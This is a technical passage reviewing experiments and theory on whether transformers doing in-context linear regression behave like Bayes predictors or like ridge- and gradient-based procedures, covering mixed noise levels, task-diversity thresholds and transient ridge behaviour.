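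In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer at noise standard deviation 0.1 and another at 0.5, then tested each at both levels. The inputs had 20 dimensions and the weights had variance 1/20, so the Bayes-optimal ridge penalties were 0.2 and 5. Each transformer came close to the best possible error at its own noise level and did worse at the other.

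A fixed penalty predicts this, and it also predicts that error increases more when the penalty is too small than when it is too large. With 20 examples, random-matrix formulas give an expected squared error of about 1.2 for the penalty of 0.2 at the higher noise level, compared with about 0.4 for the right penalty and 1 for answering zero every time. At the lower noise level, the penalty of 5 gives about 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the right penalty. Bai and colleagues compared errors and did not fit a penalty to the networks' answers, so their result shows that the networks did not fully adapt, but not whether they kept exactly the training penalty.

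### Akyürek and colleagues' noise sweep

Akyürek and colleagues varied both the noise variance σ² and the weight variance τ² in an 8-dimensional problem. For each combination, they measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression with various penalties, averaged over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. In every combination, the best-fitting penalty was the Bayes penalty σ²/τ².

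How much this shows depends on whether they trained a new network for each combination. They write that they add noise "to the training data", which suggests they did, but they don't say so explicitly. If they did, the sweep tests how well networks fit the Bayes predictor on prompts like those seen in training, and doesn't test noise mismatch. If a single frozen network produced all the results, it would have had to infer the noise and weight variances from a few examples, and the sweep would be evidence against a Bayes predictor with fixed training values.

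On the more likely reading, the sweep still rules out least squares, which has a penalty of zero whatever the training noise. It does not rule out a gradient procedure whose constants are learned in training. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best step size for a single gradient step on the summed loss is 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²/τ²), so training on noisier data shortens the step just as it raises the ridge penalty. The sweep compared the network with regularised linear models, not with retuned gradient descent.

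Akyürek and colleagues checked how well a linear function of the query could fit their network's answers in noiseless problems, and found that the answers became linear only gradually as the number of examples grew. With few examples, no ridge penalty can match such a network exactly.

### Mixing noise levels in training

If the noise level varies across training prompts, the Bayes predictor must infer it from each prompt. Its predictions then differ from those of every fixed-penalty method on ordinary training prompts, so a test can use those prompts and doesn't have to settle what a prior implies for prompts that training never produces.

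Suppose the noise variance takes one of K values σ₁², …, σ_K², with probabilities α₁, …, α_K, and stays the same throughout a prompt. The Bayes predictor is an average of K ridge regressions:

ŵ = Σₖ pₖ (XᵀX + λₖI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with λₖ = σₖ²/τ².

The weight pₖ is the probability of noise level k given the prompt. It is proportional to αₖ times the probability density of the labels at that noise level, which is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σₖ²I + τ²XXᵀ. Because the weights depend on the labels, the predictor is no longer linear in the labels, though it is still linear in the query.

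Suppose a one-dimensional regression has four inputs of 1, weight variance 1, and noise variance 1 or 4 with equal probability. The labels (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, −2, 4, −2) both add up to 4, so XᵀX and Xᵀy are 4 in both prompts and the least-squares estimate is 1. Ridge regression with penalty 1 gives 0.8 for both. Any other fixed penalty, and any fixed number of gradient or Newton steps, also gives the two prompts equal estimates, because these methods use the labels only through Xᵀy.

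The Bayes predictor also uses the scatter. Let R be the sum of squared residuals around the least-squares fit, which is 0 for the first set of labels and 36 for the second. When the least-squares estimate is 1, the density of the labels at noise variance σ² is proportional to

(σ²)^(−3/2) (σ² + 4)^(−1/2) exp(−R/(2σ²) − 2/(σ² + 4)).

For (1, 1, 1, 1), this makes a noise variance of 1 about 8.7 times as likely as 4, so a variance of 1 has probability 0.897. The estimate is 0.897 × 0.8 + 0.103 × 0.5, or about 0.77. For (4, −2, 4, −2), a noise variance of 4 is almost certain, and the estimate is 0.50.

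A procedure does not have to be Bayesian to react to scatter. One alternative is to pick whichever noise level is more probable and use its penalty. Another is to estimate the noise variance as R/(n − d), which is R/3 here, and plug it into ridge regression. Two more sets of labels with the same sum help to separate these methods:

| Labels | R | Fixed penalty 1 | Pick the likelier noise level | Plug in R/3 | Bayes average |
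|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2.4, −0.4, 2.4, −0.4 | 7.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 4, −2, 4, −2 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two outer rows show whether a network adapts at all, and they separate the Bayes average from the plug-in method, which relies too heavily on its noise estimate whether that estimate is low or high. They barely separate averaging over the two noise levels from picking one, which requires prompts with ambiguous scatter. The two noise levels are equally probable at R of about 5.8, where the answer from picking jumps from 0.8 to 0.5 and the Bayes average passes smoothly through 0.65. Such prompts are common in training, since R averages 3 at the lower noise level and 12 at the higher.

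Another check is to double every label, which doubles the estimate of any method that is linear in the labels. But when (2, 0, 2, 0) becomes (4, 0, 4, 0), the Bayes estimate rises only from 0.70 to 1.01, because the larger scatter makes the higher noise level more likely.

Average error is a poor way to tell these methods apart. In this example, the best fixed penalty is 2.5, the mean noise variance, and its expected squared error is 0.385, compared with about 0.37 for the Bayes predictor. An imperfect network's other errors could easily exceed this difference, so average loss alone may not show whether the network adapts to the noise. Comparing its predictions on pairs of prompts with the same Xᵀy but different scatter tests this directly.

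### What trained networks do with mixed noise

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained linear-attention networks of one to seven layers on prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. Each prompt had one noise standard deviation, drawn uniformly up to a maximum in some experiments and from two or three fixed values in others. They proved that such a network's output is always a weight vector applied to the query, although the weight vector can depend on the examples in complicated ways. The architecture therefore allows the kind of dependence that the Bayes average requires.

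They compared networks with full weight matrices, networks with diagonal ones, and a more restricted diagonal version that can only run GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. They also ran ridge regression with one tuned penalty, with a plugged-in noise estimate, and with a plugged-in estimate that they then scaled and capped to minimise the evaluation loss. The figures below are squared errors in excess of those of ridge regression that knows each prompt's true noise, with σ the noise standard deviation and seven layers in each network:

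| Method | σ uniform from 0 to 5 | σ = 1 or 3 | σ = 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD++ network | 0.344 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Diagonal network | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Full network | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Ridge, one tuned penalty | 0.365 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, plug-in noise estimate | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, tuned plug-in estimate | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

The GD++ network does about as well as ridge regression with a single penalty, and in the two experiments with fixed noise levels their figures are identical to three decimals. This is expected of a procedure that uses the labels only through Xᵀy. The full and diagonal networks do far better, so they must be adapting to the noise in each prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues report that two-layer networks still behaved as if there were one intermediate noise level, and that with three or more layers the results improved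 quickly across the noise range.

They traced the adaptation to two terms that GD++ lacks. One shrinks the network's running copy of the labels by a factor that depends on their sum of squares, so noisy prompts lead to smaller predictions. The other shortens the effective gradient step when the residuals are large, similar to stopping gradient descent early on noisy data. This explanation is algorithmic, but the algorithm is more flexible than gradient descent with a fixed step.

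The result does not count against the Bayesian explanation, because Vladymyrov and colleagues do not compare the networks with the Bayes predictor. They present the networks as having discovered a new optimisation algorithm, and describe the mixed-noise problem as having no obvious closed-form solution. With two or three noise levels, however, the Bayes predictor is the average of ridge regressions given above, which a computer can evaluate exactly for 20 examples. If the noise level is uniformly distributed, averaging over a fine grid of levels would be accurate enough. No method can have a lower expected error than the Bayes predictor, so its excess error for σ = 1 or 3 is at most about 0.010, apart from sampling error in the evaluation. Computing that excess error would show whether the full network approximates the Bayes predictor well or is only better than the plug-in methods. The reported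 figures are also the best of five training runs, so they are weak evidence of what a typical run learns.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also tested the networks at noise levels not used in training. After training on σ = 1 or 3, the full network had lower error than the diagonal one at those levels but higher error at unseen ones. This might be because the full network more closely approximates the Bayes predictor for two noise levels, which assumes no other levels exist, or because its fit to the training levels is irregular.

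Extreme noise would separate the explanations better. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two linear layers can match ridge regression at two noise levels when prompts are very long and inputs are scaled so that XᵀX is the identity. In their construction, the fraction of the least-squares estimate that the network keeps falls linearly with the noise variance. If the training variances are 1 and 4 and the weights have variance 1, the correct fractions are 0.5 and 0.2, so the line is 0.6 − 0.1σ². At a noise variance of 9, the network's fraction is −0.3, which gives its predictions the wrong sign. The Bayes predictor for the training distribution would use a noise variance of 4, the highest in training, and keep 0.2. Ridge regression with the correct noise variance would keep 0.1.

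### Choosing a penalty or averaging over penalties

To handle mixed noise levels, the theoretical construction of Bai and colleagues splits the examples in the prompt into a training part and a validation part. It fits ridge regressions to the training part with K different penalties, one for each noise level. It then predicts with the fit that has the lowest error on the validation part, or with a blend of fits that are nearly tied. They prove that a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the context length and a number of attention heads proportional to K.

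For long prompts in many dimensions, the expected loss of this construction exceeds the Bayes predictor's by at most a constant times ((log K)/n)^(1/3). The same bound applies to the average squared gap between their predictions. The predictions therefore converge as prompts grow, so a test that uses only long prompts will not separate the two methods. The convergence may be slow, since an eightfold increase in context length halves the bound.

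On short prompts, validation gives an answer that depends on the order of the examples. Suppose it fits on the first two examples and validates on the last two, with penalties of 1 and 4 and all inputs equal to 1. For the labels (4, −2, 4, −2), the two fits are 0.67 and 0.33. The validation labels average 1, so the method selects 0.67. If the same labels arrive as (4, 4, −2, −2), the fits are 2.67 and 1.33, the validation labels average −2, and the method selects 1.33. The Bayes estimate is 0.50 in both orders. A large dependence on order would be evidence against exact posterior averaging, but it would not prove that the network uses validation, because an imperfectly trained transformer may also treat early and late examples differently.

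Another test is to change how often each noise level appears in training. Validation uses only the prompt and its list of penalties, so this change doesn't affect its answers, but it shifts the Bayes average by a known amount. If training uses noise variance 4 nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the Bayes estimate for (1, 1, 1, 1) drops from 0.77 to 0.65. Networks trained with these two proportions should differ by that much if the Bayesian explanation is right.

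Bai and colleagues did not make these comparisons. Their transformers trained on mixed noise came close to the best possible error at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. With 20 examples in the prompt, one such network beat ridge regression with any single penalty. This is good evidence of adaptation, which they call algorithm selection, but averaging by posterior probability would also produce it.

### Mixing function families

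Panwar and colleagues object to the selection account on the grounds that a Bayes predictor does not need a separate step for recognising the task. If training prompts come from m families of functions with probabilities α₁, …, α_m, the Bayes predictor is

β₁M₁(P) + … + β_mM_m(P),

where Mᵢ(P) is the best prediction for prompt P within family i, and βᵢ is the probability of family i given the prompt. The mixed-noise predictor is a special case. The same examples that determine the prediction within each family also determine the βᵢ, so the network can become surer of the family and of the function at the same time.

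To test this, they chose two families for which the formula can be computed exactly. The inputs had 10 dimensions and the labels had no noise. The first entry of w was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine entries were standard Gaussian in both. They trained a 12-layer transformer on an equal mixture of the two families, then compared it with the Bayes predictors for each family and for the mixture.

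After a single example, the competing predictors can give very different estimates of the first weight on this problem. If the first entry of the input is 1, the squares of the other nine add up to 9, and the label is 3, then the probability that the first weight is 3 is 0.88, and the Bayes estimate of that weight is 2.28. Picking the likelier family gives 3. Minimum-norm least squares, which ignores the prior, gives 0.3. The best predictor that is linear in the label gives 1.5, so even a preconditioned gradient step with ideal constants gives an estimate well below the Bayes estimate. With no examples, the Bayes predictor predicts zero and has an expected squared error of 18, while picking a family at random has an expected squared error of 27.

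The transformer's errors matched those of the Bayes predictor for the mixture almost exactly, whichever family the prompt came from. Both reached zero at 10 examples. The Bayes predictor for the wrong family got worse as examples accumulated, because its prior excluded the true task. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the network's implied weights by giving it 20 queries after each set of examples, and these weights were nearly identical to the mixture predictor's at every context length. This is stronger evidence than the error curves, because two methods can have the same average error but make different predictions.

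Of these results, this one most clearly favours the Bayesian explanation. However, the test prompts came from the training distribution, so it shows only that the network learned the right function there, including its nonlinear dependence on the labels. It does not show how the network computes that function. A network could calculate a prediction for each family, work out the families' probabilities and use them to average the predictions, which would be selection with soft weights. The result is evidence against the network picking a single family, particularly on short prompts, where picking and averaging differ most.

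Wakayama and Suzuki's mixture of linear and nonlinear tasks extends the result beyond linear functions. Panwar and colleagues also trained on mixtures of dense regression, sparse regression (where most weights are zero), regression with weights of ±1, small neural networks and decision trees. On these, the mixture-trained transformer performed similarly to transformers trained on a single family. This shows that one network can handle several families, but it doesn't test whether the network matches the Bayes predictor.

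To separate picking one function family from averaging over families, a training mixture should have families that remain plausible for several examples while predicting different answers. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression mixed with linear classification, where every label is 1 or −1. The network came close to least squares on regression and to logistic regression (a standard method for two-valued labels) on classification. But one label is practically enough to identify the task, so picking and averaging give the same answer after one example, and this mixture cannot separate them.

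### When one family contains another

The test is also informative when one family contains the other. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) trained transformers on sequences from two kinds of Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the last symbol (order 1) or the last three (order 3). Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities ignore the two older symbols, so the order-3 family can explain any sequence that an order-1 chain produces.

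After enough training, the network's predictions were closest to those obtained by counting pairs of symbols on order-1 sequences, and by counting runs of four symbols on order-3 sequences. Deora and colleagues report the same preference for the simplest sufficient family in linear regression, and explain it as Bayesian inference. A richer family spreads its probability over more data sets, so it gives less probability to data that the simpler family explains equally well. This explanation requires only that the network approximates the posterior, not that it is biased towards simplicity.

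In regression, this preference makes the shrinkage factor depend on the size of the least-squares estimate. Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, and the weights and noise have variance 1, except that in half of the training tasks the second weight is exactly zero. In prompts where XᵀX is diagonal with a second entry of 8, ridge regression with penalty 1 multiplies the least-squares estimate of the second weight by 0.89, whatever its size. The Bayes predictor also multiplies it by 0.89 when the estimate is 1.5, because an estimate that large almost rules out a weight of zero. When the estimate is 0.5, the Bayes predictor multiplies it by only 0.40. A tester can therefore hold the inputs fixed and vary the size of the second weight. A factor that grows with the estimate would count against ridge regression and gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, since their factors don't depend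 on the estimate.

The contrast is even sharper without noise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and there are 10 weights, the last five of which are zero in half of the tasks. The first five weights can always fit five examples, but if the last five are nonzero, the probability that the first five also fit a sixth example exactly is zero. So from six examples on, the Bayes predictor makes no error on tasks where the last five weights are zero. With six examples, minimum-norm least squares has an expected squared error of 40% of the squared length of the weight vector w.

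The Markov-chain comparison is less exact than these regression tests could be. It identifies which counting rule is closest to the network's answer, but not whether the network mixes the two rules in the right proportions. When the source is order-1, the rules also converge on long sequences, so only shorter contexts can distinguish them. In another experiment, GPT-4 received examples that fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of three other bits), and it consistently followed the simple rule. This shows a preference for simple rules but doesn't test the Bayesian account of that preference, because nobody can write down the Bayes predictor for GPT-4's training text.

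Panwar and colleagues obtained an apparently different result with functions built from waves of different frequencies. Their transformer showed no preference among frequencies when training represented them all equally, and it preferred low frequencies when those predominated in training. The two experiments' results are compatible if both networks approximate a posterior. A family's posterior probability depends on its share of training and on how probable the prompt's labels are under that family, so training with equal shares can produce a preference for the simpler family in one experiment and no preference in another. A tester has to calculate the posterior for the prompts at hand to predict which will happen.

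## Training on a limited number of tasks and testing on new ones

Another way to separate the explanations is to limit the number of training tasks without changing how the inputs and noise are drawn. Before training, the tester draws M weight vectors from a Gaussian and builds every training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise each time. After training, the tester freezes the network and tests it on prompts from the same M tasks and on prompts from new weight vectors drawn from the same Gaussian.

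The design gives the Bayesian explanation two candidate priors. One is the actual training distribution, which contains only M tasks, and its Bayes predictor averages over them. The other is the Gaussian from which those tasks were drawn, and its Bayes predictor is ridge regression. The training data reflect this Gaussian only through the M draws. The first predictor has the lower expected loss on the training tasks, so a network that gives ridge-like answers has not reached the lowest possible training loss.

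### The finite-task Bayes predictor

Let the training tasks be w₁, …, w_M, all equally common. The finite-task Bayes predictor gives each task a probability that depends on how well it fits the examples, and averages:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt contains a single example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The example is 0.5 away from the first line and 1.5 away from the second, so the two exponentials are e^(−0.125) = 0.88 and e^(−1.125) = 0.32. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the estimate of w is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Ridge regression with a weight variance of 1 gives 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25.

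For these two tasks the formula reduces to ŵ = tanh(Xᵀy). If the prompt comes from a new task, w = 3, with every input equal to 1 and every label equal to 3, ridge regression estimates 1.5 after one example, 2.7 after nine and 2.97 after 99. The finite-task estimate is 0.995 after one example and can never exceed 1, because the hyperbolic tangent is always below 1.

When a new task lies between the training tasks, the error of the finite-task estimate can grow with more examples. If w = 0.2 and every label is 0.2, the estimate starts at 0, then reaches 0.76 after five examples and 0.96 after ten. The error also grew with more evidence for the coin whose true bias the prior excluded.

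On the training tasks, the finite-task predictor is instead more accurate than ridge regression. If w = 1 and the prompt has four noisy examples at x = 1, the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.07 for the finite-task predictor and 0.20 for ridge regression.

### The task-diversity experiment

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* used this design in eight dimensions, with up to 16 pairs per prompt, noise variance 0.25 and standard Gaussian weights. The main network was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million prompts. The number of training tasks went up to 2^20, about a million. The study measured each network's error on training tasks and on new tasks, and the squared difference between its predictions and those of both the finite-task predictor and ridge regression.

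With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks closely followed the finite-task predictor's, and the transformer did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its error moved from the finite-task predictor's towards ridge regression's. It became much better than the finite-task predictor on new tasks but worse than it on the training tasks.

A smooth crossover in the error curves could simply mean that larger lists take longer to learn, so the study kept each list fixed and trained on more prompts, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. One would expect more prompts per task to move every network towards the finite-task predictor, and networks with lists of up to 16,384 tasks (2^14) did move away from ridge regression. From 32,768 tasks (2^15) upward, however, more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks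 and new ones. The study defines its task diversity threshold by this reversal. Even at the smallest batch size, each of the 32,768 tasks had appeared in about 3,900 prompts, so the network had plenty of chances to learn the list.

Several controls support the reversal:

- Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size put the threshold in the same place.
- A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it stayed there when the network trained on eight times as many prompts.
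- In the smaller network, the step at which predictions came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47 for lists of up to about 1,000 tasks. Beyond that the pattern broke, and the distance from ridge regression fell throughout training.

The study also tested weight vectors on paths between pairs of training tasks, rescaled so that they did not shrink in the middle. With 32 training tasks, the transformer matched the finite-task predictor along the whole path and did badly at the midpoint. With 1,024 tasks, it was between the finite-task predictor and ridge regression at the midpoint, and with 32,768 it did as well there as ridge regression.

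The finite-task predictor was still not a good general method by then. For a new weight vector of typical length (about 2.8 in eight dimensions), the nearest of 32,768 random training tasks is about 0.95 away, whereas ridge regression with 15 examples estimates the weights to within roughly 0.5. The training tasks are too sparse to approximate the Gaussian, and they get sparser quickly as dimensions are added. The transformer's threshold, however, rose only from about 2^14 tasks in eight dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. With a million training tasks, the transformer's distance from ridge regression hardly depended on the dimension, while the finite-task predictor's distance grew with it.

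### Which explanations the experiment excludes

The study calls the result non-Bayesian because the network departs from the Bayes predictor *for its training distribution*. The evidence is strong in this sense, because that predictor would have had a lower training loss than the network, and more training on the same tasks moved the network further from it.

The result also counts against one simple algorithmic explanation, that the network runs plain least squares. Plain least squares is very unstable when the number of noisy examples is close to the number of dimensions. With Gaussian inputs in eight dimensions, its expected squared error is infinite at seven, eight and nine examples. The study averages error over all context lengths up to the maximum, so a network whose average error is close to that of ridge regression cannot be running plain least squares at every length. It must apply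 some form of shrinkage, either from a prior or from a procedure such as gradient descent stopped early.

The network may still be a Bayes predictor whose prior is smoother than the list of training tasks, or it may run a general regression procedure with constants learned in training. The study tested one version of the smoother prior, replacing each training task with a Gaussian centred on it and choosing the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the transformer had lower error on new tasks than this smoothed predictor. The study concludes that the network does something more sophisticated than smoothing over memorized training tasks.

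The conclusion holds for that kind of blurring, but other kinds would do better. The training tasks already have variance 1 in each direction, so adding clouds of variance ε² makes a prior with variance 1 + ε², which is too wide. A tester could instead multiply every training task by a number a between 0 and 1 and give its cloud variance 1 − a², which keeps the overall variance at about 1. At a = 1 this prior is the exact list, and at a = 0 it is the Gaussian, whose Bayes predictor is ridge regression. Ridge regression has the lowest possible expected error on new tasks, so the transformer could not beat the best member of this family. It would be more useful to measure which value of a best reproduces the transformer's predictions, and whether the fit is close.

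The study also drew training tasks from a Laplace distribution and again found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. Above it, more training reduced the error on new tasks towards that of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The study takes this as evidence that networks learn the best predictor for the distribution the training tasks came from, which favours the smoother prior. But the study compares average errors and does not include ridge regression, and a ridge-like procedure might have an error almost as low.

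### Ridge-like answers that fade

A network's behavior can change during training in ways that its final answers don't show. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked two-layer transformers throughout training on sets of 1 to 32,768 tasks and on unlimited tasks. The problems again had eight dimensions and at most 16 pairs, with noise variance 0.125.

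Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended close to the finite-task predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and later rose to that of the finite-task predictor. The error began to rise after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks, and after about 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge and credit Panwar and colleagues with first observing it.

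Carroll and colleagues also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts at about 2,200 points in training, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. One direction separated ridge regression from the finite-task predictor. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. They warn that principal component analysis can produce such bends from random motion, so they rely on the paths' agreement with the error on new tasks. Predictions after two to four examples contributed most to the direction separating the two predictors. These context lengths are the most useful for telling the predictors apart, because longer prompts from a training task bring both close to the truth.

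The fading means that a single test of a trained network can support either prior, depending on when training stopped. It also raises doubts about how general any particular threshold is:

| Network | Parameters | Training prompts | Tasks at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, *Pretraining task diversity* | about 1.6 million | 128 to 512 million | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Four layers, *Pretraining task diversity* | about 0.2 million | 128 million to 1 billion | 2,048 to 4,096 |
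| Two layers, Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million | 154 million | 128 to 362 |

The first two parameter counts assume GPT-2's usual proportions. The rows are only roughly comparable because one study defines the switch by the effect of extra training and the other by the network's final state. Even so, the largest network switches at the shortest list. A list of 362 tasks in eight dimensions is fewer than 3,000 numbers, which a network with 2.65 million parameters has room to store. Lack of storage therefore probably doesn't explain the switch in that network, though having only two layers might make the list hard to use. Adding layers to the four-layer network raised the threshold.

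### Weighing fit against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the fading as a changing balance between accuracy and simplicity. They borrow a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference over the parameters of models such as neural networks. In that theory, the posterior prefers a simple but less accurate solution until the number of training samples n is large enough that

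n × (loss gap) > (complexity gap) × log n.

If the loss gap were 0.01 and the complexity gap 50, the finite-task solution would replace ridge regression at about 55,000 samples. With a loss gap of 0.001, the switch would happen at about 670,000. Longer task lists bring the finite-task predictor closer to ridge regression, which shrinks the loss gap, and they also make the finite-task solution more complex. Both changes delay the switch.

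To check the complexity side of the explanation, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that matter near a given solution. For networks that had learned their list, the coefficient rose with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge-like networks at about the lengths where the fading begins. But it unexpectedly stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks only partly match the finite-task predictor. They could not estimate the coefficient for a finite-task solution on long lists because no network reached one.

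The theory also predicts that ridge regression always gives way eventually, but above the threshold it did not. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. They also raise the possibility that gradient-based training doesn't follow the Bayesian rule.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar idea into a formula for the network's predictions. The network's answer is

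p × (finite-task prediction) + (1 − p) × (ridge prediction),

and the weight p depends on the amount of training N and the number of tasks M:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M).

Here ΔL(M) is how much lower the finite-task predictor's loss is on training prompts, and ΔK(M) is how much more complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and then raise the result to a power β that they fit. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence build up more slowly than the amount of training, as in the power laws that describe how a network's loss falls. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like ridge regression. Later the loss term can overtake it, and setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time at which that happens:

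N* = (ΔK(M)/(γΔL(M)))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, halving the loss gap would make the switch take four times as long. For long lists ΔL is close to zero, so N* can exceed the length of any practical training run. A threshold would then appear even though, under this account, the network could eventually learn its list.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. In each setting they fitted the three constants α, β and γ to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, then compared predictions across all of them. On regression, the average R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) was 0.97. The fitted p had a correlation of 0.99 with a separate measure of how close the network was to each predictor. The correlation is stronger evidence than the R², because any mixture of the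 finite-task and ridge predictions will have a high R² when the two nearly coincide. Wider networks learned the list more readily, and their fitted complexity penalty was lower.

The weight p depends on the training history but not on the prompt, which makes a sharper test possible. In the earlier example with tasks w = 1 and w = −1, if p = 0.5 and nine examples at x = 1 have labels averaging 3, the formula gives half of 1 plus half of 2.7, or 1.85. Given the same labels, a Bayes predictor whose prior puts half its probability on the list and half on the Gaussian would put almost all of its posterior probability on the Gaussian and estimate 2.7.

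No other prior on w would reproduce the fixed average either. As examples accumulate, a Bayes predictor converges to the weight closest to the true one among those its prior allows. The fixed average converges to 2 when w = 3, so a prior that reproduced it would have to allow a weight of 2. A Bayes predictor with that prior would converge to 2 when w = 2, but the fixed average converges to 1.5. A network that follows the formula at intermediate values of p is therefore not a Bayes predictor within a prompt, even if training chose p in a Bayesian way. The difference would show on new tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and checked their formula on training tasks, and name new tasks as the next step.

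### The dispute over the word "non-Bayesian"

The disagreement is partly factual. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their main text, they show a network trained on a long list of tasks drifting slowly towards the finite-task predictor, but on the urn problem, not regression. The two observations may be compatible. A network could approach ridge regression while it is still learning to do regression, then drift away too slowly for the change to be visible in the run. Training networks above the threshold for longer and testing them on both kinds of task could settle this for regression.

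The rest of the dispute is about what to call Bayesian. *Pretraining task diversity* applies the word to the trained network, comparing its answers with those of the Bayes predictor for the training prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues also apply it to training. They argue that, given a preference for simple predictors, learning ridge regression can be the Bayes-optimal response to a long list of training tasks, and that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Carroll and colleagues suggest the term "non-Bayesian pre-training" for cases where training stays at ridge regression even though the theory predicts it should move away.

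Wurgaft and colleagues make a testable prediction because their formula specifies how p should change with N and M. Without such a formula, calling the network Bayesian under *some* preference for simplicity would explain very little, since a suitable preference could account for almost any departure from the finite-task predictor. Their claim concerns only which function training selects, so it leaves the algorithmic explanation open.

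### Whether the switch needs attention

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* derives a similar switch for a single layer of linear attention. The analysis is for the limit where the input dimension d goes to infinity, with the context length and the number of training tasks M proportional to d and the number of training prompts proportional to d². When the context length and the amount of training data are both large, the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks is proportional to 1 − M/d for M below d and is zero for M above d. The switch therefore comes at one training task per input dimension. Some of the derivations are heuristic, but simulations agree with them.

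The factor 1 − M/d is the average share of a new task's squared length that lies outside the M directions spanned by the training weight vectors. Like the one-layer networks described earlier, the layer multiplies Xᵀy by a learned matrix. When M is smaller than d, training does not push this matrix to preserve directions outside that span, so the layer loses that part of a new task.

Such a layer cannot compute the finite-task predictor, whose probabilities are exponential functions of the labels. It can use little more than the covariance of the training tasks, which can be estimated from a number of tasks proportional to d. The finite-task predictor uses the position of every task, and it needs exponentially many tasks in d before it does well on new ones. One possible reason a network might act as if it had a smoother prior is that it can use only a few summary statistics of the training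 tasks, and these are close to the Gaussian's after relatively few tasks.

The theory matches the transformer results in how the threshold grows with dimension but not in its size. In *Pretraining task diversity*, the switch came at about 2,000 tasks per dimension for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The linear-attention study also included a small nonlinear transformer, trained in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, whose gap came close to zero at slightly fewer than one task per dimension. That network trained on a fixed set of 10d² prompts (4,000 in 20 dimensions), so it had far less data from which to learn a long list of tasks than a network that sees 128 million prompts.

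All of these networks contain attention, so the experiments cannot show whether a multilayer perceptron would switch too. A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers, and here it would receive the whole prompt as one long list of numbers. The linear-attention theory gives some reason to expect that it could switch, because training the simplified layer amounts to fitting one penalised linear regression on products of labels and inputs, and any model that fitted the same regression would switch at the same point. However, a perceptron would first have to learn to form those products. The linear-attention study proposes that its layer is close to the minimum needed for the task, and leaves open when models without built-in products can learn regression in context.

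If perceptrons showed the switch, explanations that equate one attention layer with one gradient step could not explain why networks abandon their list of tasks, though they could still describe how a transformer computes its ridge-like answers. Explanations based on simplicity, limited training or summary statistics would gain support, because they do not depend on the architecture. If perceptrons did not show the switch, the tester would first need to train one on unlimited tasks to find out whether perceptrons can do in-context regression at all.

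### Separating a smoother prior from a general procedure

When the training tasks come from a Gaussian, a Bayesian predictor with a smoother prior and a general procedure with ridge-like shrinkage can be the same function. In that case, no choice of M, the number of training tasks, will separate them. The tester has to draw the training tasks from a distribution whose Bayes predictor is far from ridge regression.

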